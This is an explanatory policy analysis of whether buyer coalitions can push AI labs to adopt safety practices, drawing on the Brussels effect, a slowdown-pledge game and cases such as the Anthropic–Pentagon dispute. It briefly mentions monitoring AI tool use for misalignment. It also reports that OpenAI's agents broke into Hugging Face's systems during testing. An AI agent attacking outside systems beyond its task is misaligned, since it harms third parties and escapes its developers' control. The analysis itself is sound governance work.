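A lab may apply a safety practice to every customer even when limiting it to some would cost less. OpenAI monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools. The computing cost is significant, and OpenAI could have monitored only customers who asked for it, but a model that attacked somebody's systems would cause OpenAI serious trouble whoever the customer was.

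Bradford's other conditions are harder for a coalition to meet than for the European Union. One is market size. A lab may want to keep a coalition that provides 13% of its revenue, but the other 87% comes from outsiders, and if they dislike the compliant version, the lab has good reason to sell them a different one. Another condition is that the rules must be stricter than what companies already do.

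Bradford also requires that a regulator be able to write good rules and enforce them. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the European Commission expected its AI Act to need only 1 to 25 extra staff in each member state. A coalition of large banks could therefore probably afford as many specialists as a national regulator. But the coalition could not fine a lab, and it could inspect one only if the contract allowed it.

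A coalition is weakest on the condition that Bradford calls inelasticity, which *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains as the limited ability of producers to divert their activities away from the regulated market. A lab with other customers waiting can easily divert its sales to them. The coalition's members can leave too. A bank can quit without moving its offices, whereas few Europeans would emigrate to escape an EU rule about chatbots.

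Bradford's remaining condition, non-divisibility, is met when separating the versions is impossible or too expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a company that already sells different versions in different markets is more likely to respond to a new rule with another version, and frontier labs already have tiers and filters that lower the cost of doing so. But they also argue that a single version is more likely in industries that replace their products often. Labs release new models every few months and would have to rebuild or retest a separate model for the coalition each time, which adds to the cost.

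Reputation can also discourage a double standard. European consumer groups have criticised Nestlé for applying lower standards in factories that supply other countries, and employees at technology companies have protested publicly against their employers' decisions. A lab that reserved its safest practices for a few large customers might face similar complaints, particularly from its own researchers.

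### Early evidence from European AI rules

Even the best-known Brussels effect is incomplete. Europe's data protection law gives people the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, but Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that only 58% of popular websites gave Americans both.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", published in 2022 when the EU's AI Act was only a proposal, predicted which of the Act's rules companies would also follow outside Europe. It expected little spread from a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, because a company can add a line of text for European users alone. It considered medical devices much more likely to follow European rules everywhere, since separate versions might need separate clinical studies. For foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, it expected an effect in some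 cases, depending partly on whether compliance required changes as early as training. It also noted that a company could avoid the requirements for high-risk uses by prohibiting those uses, as OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already did for many of them. A lab could likewise respond to a hospital coalition by giving up medical customers.

A study reported in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) found that the Act's influence abroad was "not yet broad-based" but was significant where companies had the strongest market incentives to comply. This fits the theory, but it is an early test because Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the effect in high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

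Anthropic is a more direct example. It has one compliance framework for both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes using outside evaluators. An Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in Europe, but European and American customers use the same weights, so outside tests done for a European rule also cover the model sold in America. The rules may not have caused the testing, because Anthropic's own safety policy already committed it to regular evaluations.

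### Practices that a lab will adopt only if its rivals do

Some conditions are hard for a lab to accept mainly because its competitors don't face them. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a lab will sometimes slow down alone. But the training pause followed a serious incident, lasted two weeks, and came with what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. A lab would find an open-ended slowdown much harder to accept.

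A coalition could ask several vendors at once to slow down. Suppose it again spends $12 billion a year with each of Birch and Cedar, and each lab has revenue of $60 billion and a margin of 50%. With a replacement rate of 0.5, losing the coalition costs either lab $3 billion a year in profit. If both slow down, each loses $2 billion. If only Birch slows down, it loses $10 billion because its models fall behind, but gains $6 billion because the coalition moves its Cedar spending to Birch. Cedar loses the coalition's business but gains $4 billion from customers who leave Birch. The table shows the change in yearly profit in billions of dollars, with Birch's figure first.

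| | Cedar slows down | Cedar refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Birch slows down | −2, −2 | −4, +1 |
| Birch refuses | +1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Each lab does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and each loses $3 billion. Both would have been better off slowing down together.

The coalition can change this by instead asking each lab to pledge to slow down once the other has made the same pledge, and by buying only from labs that have signed. If Cedar signs, Birch loses $2 billion by signing and $3 billion by refusing. If Cedar refuses, Birch can sign without having to slow down, and it wins Cedar's share of the coalition's business. So Birch should sign in either case, and so should Cedar. On these numbers, the pledge works when the coalition provides more than about 13% of each lab's revenue. If outsiders could replace 80% of the lost spending, the coalition would need to provide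 33%.

The calculation is much less favourable with a third lab that sells almost nothing to the coalition, perhaps because its customers are mostly consumers or a foreign government. If the pledge requires that lab's signature, it may never take effect, and the others can sign knowing they will not have to do anything. If the pledge leaves the third lab out, customers may move to it when Birch and Cedar slow down. If that raises Birch's and Cedar's losses above $3 billion each, neither has a reason to sign.

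There is some precedent for large technology companies acting together. Google, Facebook and other companies applied the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that companies in a concentrated market can coordinate in this way so that none is at a disadvantage. But removing hateful posts is much less of a sacrifice than delaying a new model.

Antitrust law may be the larger obstacle. If customers arranged for competing labs to promise to delay their products, the agreement could look like a cartel even if everyone involved wanted safer AI. A government could avoid that problem by imposing the same delay by law on all labs, including those the coalition cannot reach. Anthropic has asked for AI safety rules to be written into regulation and "applied equally across frontier model developers".

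The pledge would also have to define slowing down in a way that outsiders can check. A coalition can test a refusal filter by sending it requests, but it cannot see whether a lab has started a large training run. Outside evaluators working inside the lab could see this, and could report it if their terms allowed. Since Anthropic accepts such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, a coalition could first ask every vendor to accept them and add the joint pledge later.

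## Case reports: AI customers and vendors who parted over conditions

Some customers and AI vendors have already parted over conditions, although none of the customers formed a coalition of the kind discussed here. Such cases can show that one side found a replacement, how quickly, and on what terms, but not what would have happened without the dispute. For example, OpenAI took over from Anthropic at the Pentagon in February 2026, but it had held a Pentagon contract since June 2025 and might have sold more to the department anyway. In most public cases, talks also failed, because quiet settlements don't make the news.

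### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year Pentagon contract to build prototypes, worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year on average. The department had been using Claude since March under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

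That account comes from Anthropic's own court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing flexible. If it is accurate, a customer that provided less than 1% of revenue got most of what it wanted before either side withdrew. Anthropic gave up little by making the concessions, because they changed what one customer could do with Claude and left its other customers on their existing terms.

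Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Associated Press's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic*.

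Those few hours make the replacement look quicker than it was. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI had begun working on an alternative while the talks with Anthropic were deteriorating. The Pentagon also needed much longer to move the work than to find a willing seller, because Claude was the only model then integrated into the military's classified systems. Trump therefore allowed it six months to phase Claude out. Hospitals that left a lab would probably have a similar delay while they retested their software with another model.

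### What the Pentagon got from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms of the company's Pentagon contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved.

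The contract's wording is looser than that list. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says a later change of policy would not remove the limit, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only arrangement rules out.

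It is therefore hard to say whether the Pentagon found a more permissive vendor or a similar one that would accept its preferred phrase. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* notes that, by OpenAI's description, the new agreement has the same limits the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping. OpenAI claims that its safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract. If so, Anthropic's refusal led to little or no extra risk, even though the Pentagon replaced the company completely.

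In this dispute the vendor, rather than a buyer coalition, set the safety conditions, and the customer went elsewhere. The customer needed only one willing vendor. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an opinion article published before the deadline, argued that the few frontier labs had leverage only if they refused together. By the article's last update, xAI had reportedly agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions. Even if the other labs had all refused, the Pentagon would still have had a model, though perhaps a less capable one. A vendor that loses a large coalition is harder pressed to find a replacement, because it may need hundreds of new customers to make up the revenue.

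Money alone does not explain Anthropic's refusal. Accepting the Pentagon's wording would not have required new test facilities or delayed any model, so the cost of compliance in the threshold formula would have been close to zero unless customers or staff left in protest. Anthropic also says it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

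### How a small customer threatened a large share of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, so even at its maximum value the Pentagon contract was worth roughly half a per cent of the company's sales. Hegseth threatened far more of those sales when he said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that the designation could cover only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the dispute was in effect about how far a flow-down clause could reach.

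The difference could be very large. Suppose a lab gets 1% of its revenue from a defence ministry, 4% from contractors using its models on the ministry's work, and 25% from the same contractors' other business. The threshold calculated from Anthropic's accounts was 13% of revenue, for conditions of middling cost and a replacement rate of 0.5. On the narrow reading, the ministry can threaten only 5% of the lab's revenue, well below that threshold. On Hegseth's reading, it can threaten 30%, far above it.

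The Pentagon also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Other parts of the government followed its lead. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, ended a contract that had made Claude available to all three branches of government, according to the complaint quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

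### What other customers did

At a hearing on 10 March, Anthropic's lawyer told a federal judge that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubt about continuing to work with the company. Business Standard (2026) reports the examples he gave:

- A financial services company paused negotiations over a $50 million contract.
- A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by 10 months.
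- A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and explicitly linked the cut to the dispute.

Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the harm to 2026 revenue could range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. Deals with stated values account for only $55 million of that, including $50 million from a negotiation that might have resumed. The rest was a forecast, and Anthropic had good reason to emphasise the damage because it was asking the court to act quickly.

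The customers may also have feared angering Trump, and no private coalition could reproduce that fear. The Associated Press suggested that companies might worry about drawing his anger even if they used Claude only for non-military work. A coalition of hospitals could end its own purchases and pressure its suppliers, but an unrelated bank would have no reason to fear it.

Anthropic's revenue did not obviously suffer after the designation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it earned after the designation. Quarterly growth rose from 132% in the first quarter to 144% in the second, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), before slowing to 47%.

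This does not prove the forecast wrong. Anthropic took in $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters. If the dispute had cost it another $1 billion in sales over those six months, the loss would have been about 3% of its potential sales, too little to detect in a company growing this fast. By June, a court had also temporarily blocked the broader designation and the government-wide ban, which probably reassured some customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still warned in its October prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections.

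### Two court rulings and their bearing on a coalition

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California called one of them unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, because that law covers risks from "any person", whatever their motive.

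The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not ban Claude from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon has therefore kept roughly the narrow power that Anthropic described in March, but not the power Hegseth claimed over contractors' other business. This may still change, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

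The ruling could make some coalition conditions more expensive for a lab. The majority was concerned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might use them to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. If a coalition persuaded a lab to build similar restrictions into every model it sells, the Pentagon could raise the same objection. The lab might then lose contractors as well as the department, which would increase $g$, the share of revenue from customers who leave because the lab complies. The lab could avoid this by selling the military a version with fewer restrictions, but the condition would no longer be firm-wide. Sealed test environments and outside evaluators seem much less likely to cause this conflict, because they don't limit what a customer may do with the model.

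### Government terms that reach labs through contractors

*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how a government can influence labs that have never signed a contract with it. A contractor has to certify that it meets the government's terms, and it can be liable for false claims if a failure in its AI supply chain makes the certification untrue. It therefore has a strong reason to put similar terms into its own contracts with labs, which may cover incident reports, cooperation with audits, or limits on training with government data.

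Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as a purchasing rule that changed a whole market. It requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal version. A coalition's test reports could spread the same way if outsiders also found them useful.

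The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may also have influenced other labs. In June 2026 a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. OpenAI said within days that it would take part. Tillipman thinks the labs welcomed the order partly because they had just seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. They also had other reasons to welcome it, since they would help write the scheme's rules, and joining a voluntary scheme gave them a good argument against a compulsory one. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted government tests of unreleased models since 2024, so the new promise was a fairly small change.

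### Consumers who left ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American users' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. This is the best-known figure for the consumer reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon deal. It means nearly four times as many removals, but it doesn't show how many people left because Lee gives no number for either day. Daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, though part of this may have been the usual weekend dip. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2%.

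Some of these users went to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's American app chart on 28 February and passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time on 2 March. Claude's daily American users rose by about 27% in three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if that ratio also held in the United States, Claude's gain equalled less than half a per cent of ChatGPT's users there. Downloads of Google's Gemini also grew faster than usual. Some people who installed these apps probably kept using ChatGPT, so the new users can't all be counted as losses for OpenAI.

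OpenAI must have lost little revenue. If all 2.5 million participants claimed by QuitGPT's organisers had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, it would have lost $600 million a year. Figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) imply revenue of about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so even this implausibly high estimate is just over 2% of annual revenue at that pace. By November ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers and nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million weekly users in March.

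Even so, OpenAI changed the contract within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon to rework the agreement and admitted that the company had rushed its announcement. On 2 March OpenAI published an added clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers tracking people with data bought from commercial brokers, such as location records, whereas the original wording mentioned only private information. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

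Axios links the change to the public backlash, which came from more than consumers. Critics of the deal also doubted that it would protect civil liberties, and dozens of AI scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court. This evidence doesn't show how much the lost subscriptions mattered. Both sides also gave up little by accepting the clause, since OpenAI says the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety, quoted by SA Observer, called the amendment a step in the right direction but said he would need to see the whole contract to judge it with any confidence.

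Under the threshold formula, a small loss of customers should be enough to win a concession when the lab gives up very little by making it. A boycott of the same size that demanded a long pause in training would have been far less likely to succeed.

### Business customers after the agent break-ins

The break-ins that became public from July 2026 onward may be a better test of whether buyers care about conduct. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so the failure was in how OpenAI developed and contained its models. Yet OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, when the public learned of the attack, reaching $10 billion. If any customers left over the attack, their departure did not stop OpenAI from growing quickly that quarter.

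Fast growth could easily hide some cancellations. If customers who would have provided 5% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had left over the break-ins, growth without that loss would have been 58%. Businesses with yearly contracts may also wait until renewal to leave. A bank that responded by demanding audit rights or faster incident reports would still pay its bill, so its new conditions would not appear in the revenue figures.

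A comparison with Anthropic, whose growth slowed in the same quarter, doesn't isolate the effect of the break-ins either, because Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists other possible reasons for the slower quarter, including seasonal demand and problems with Fable's 30-day data retention rule. If thezvi is right about the rule, Anthropic lost some sales because of a safety measure. Those sales would count towards $g$, but no one outside the company can yet say how large they were.

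### Google and Project Maven

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive arguing that the company should not be in the business of war (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026). In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons.

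The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. By the end of 2019 the data-analysis company Palantir had reportedly taken over Google's work, and it later became Maven's main software supplier, with a contract that grew to more than $1 billion. Google's departure probably caused some delay, but the military still used AI to analyse drone footage. The departure also gave a company without Google's objections the chance to become an established supplier.

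Google gradually returned to defence work. In December 2022 it won one of four places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles, and that July it won a Pentagon AI contract with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Its employees had changed Google's conduct for several years, but they had no contract obliging it to keep its promise once the controversy had faded and competitors were winning the business.

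### Speed of replacement and changes in conduct

| Case | How fast the replacement came | What changed in conduct or terms |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | A new vendor within hours, but six months to phase out Claude | Anthropic dropped most limits on use before the split and kept two |
| Businesses worried by the Anthropic dispute | Unknown, though Anthropic's total revenue kept rising | Anthropic kept the two limits |
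| Consumers and ChatGPT | Users could switch apps within minutes | OpenAI added limits on surveillance within days |
| Businesses after the break-ins | Quarterly revenue cannot show it | OpenAI tightened its security after its own agents' attack, with no known demand from buyers |
| Google and Project Maven | Palantir had reportedly taken over by the end of 2019 | Google promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025 |

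Customers found replacement vendors quickly in every case where the evidence shows how long it took, but how vendors fared after losing customers is less clear. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and still grew, at a time when it had more demand than it could serve. That is consistent with a high replacement rate when a small customer leaves. It provides little evidence about a coalition worth 20% of revenue, because there might not be enough waiting customers to replace one that large.

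The fastest changes were to the terms of a single contract. OpenAI could add a clause on surveillance over a weekend, and Anthropic could relax its limits for one department without retraining Claude for anyone else. Neither the Pentagon nor the ChatGPT boycotters asked for changes in how a lab develops its models. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on use, and the boycott was mainly about whom OpenAI sold to. Sealed test environments would take longer and cost more, and a coalition that demanded them would need to inspect the work for months before it knew whether the lab had complied.
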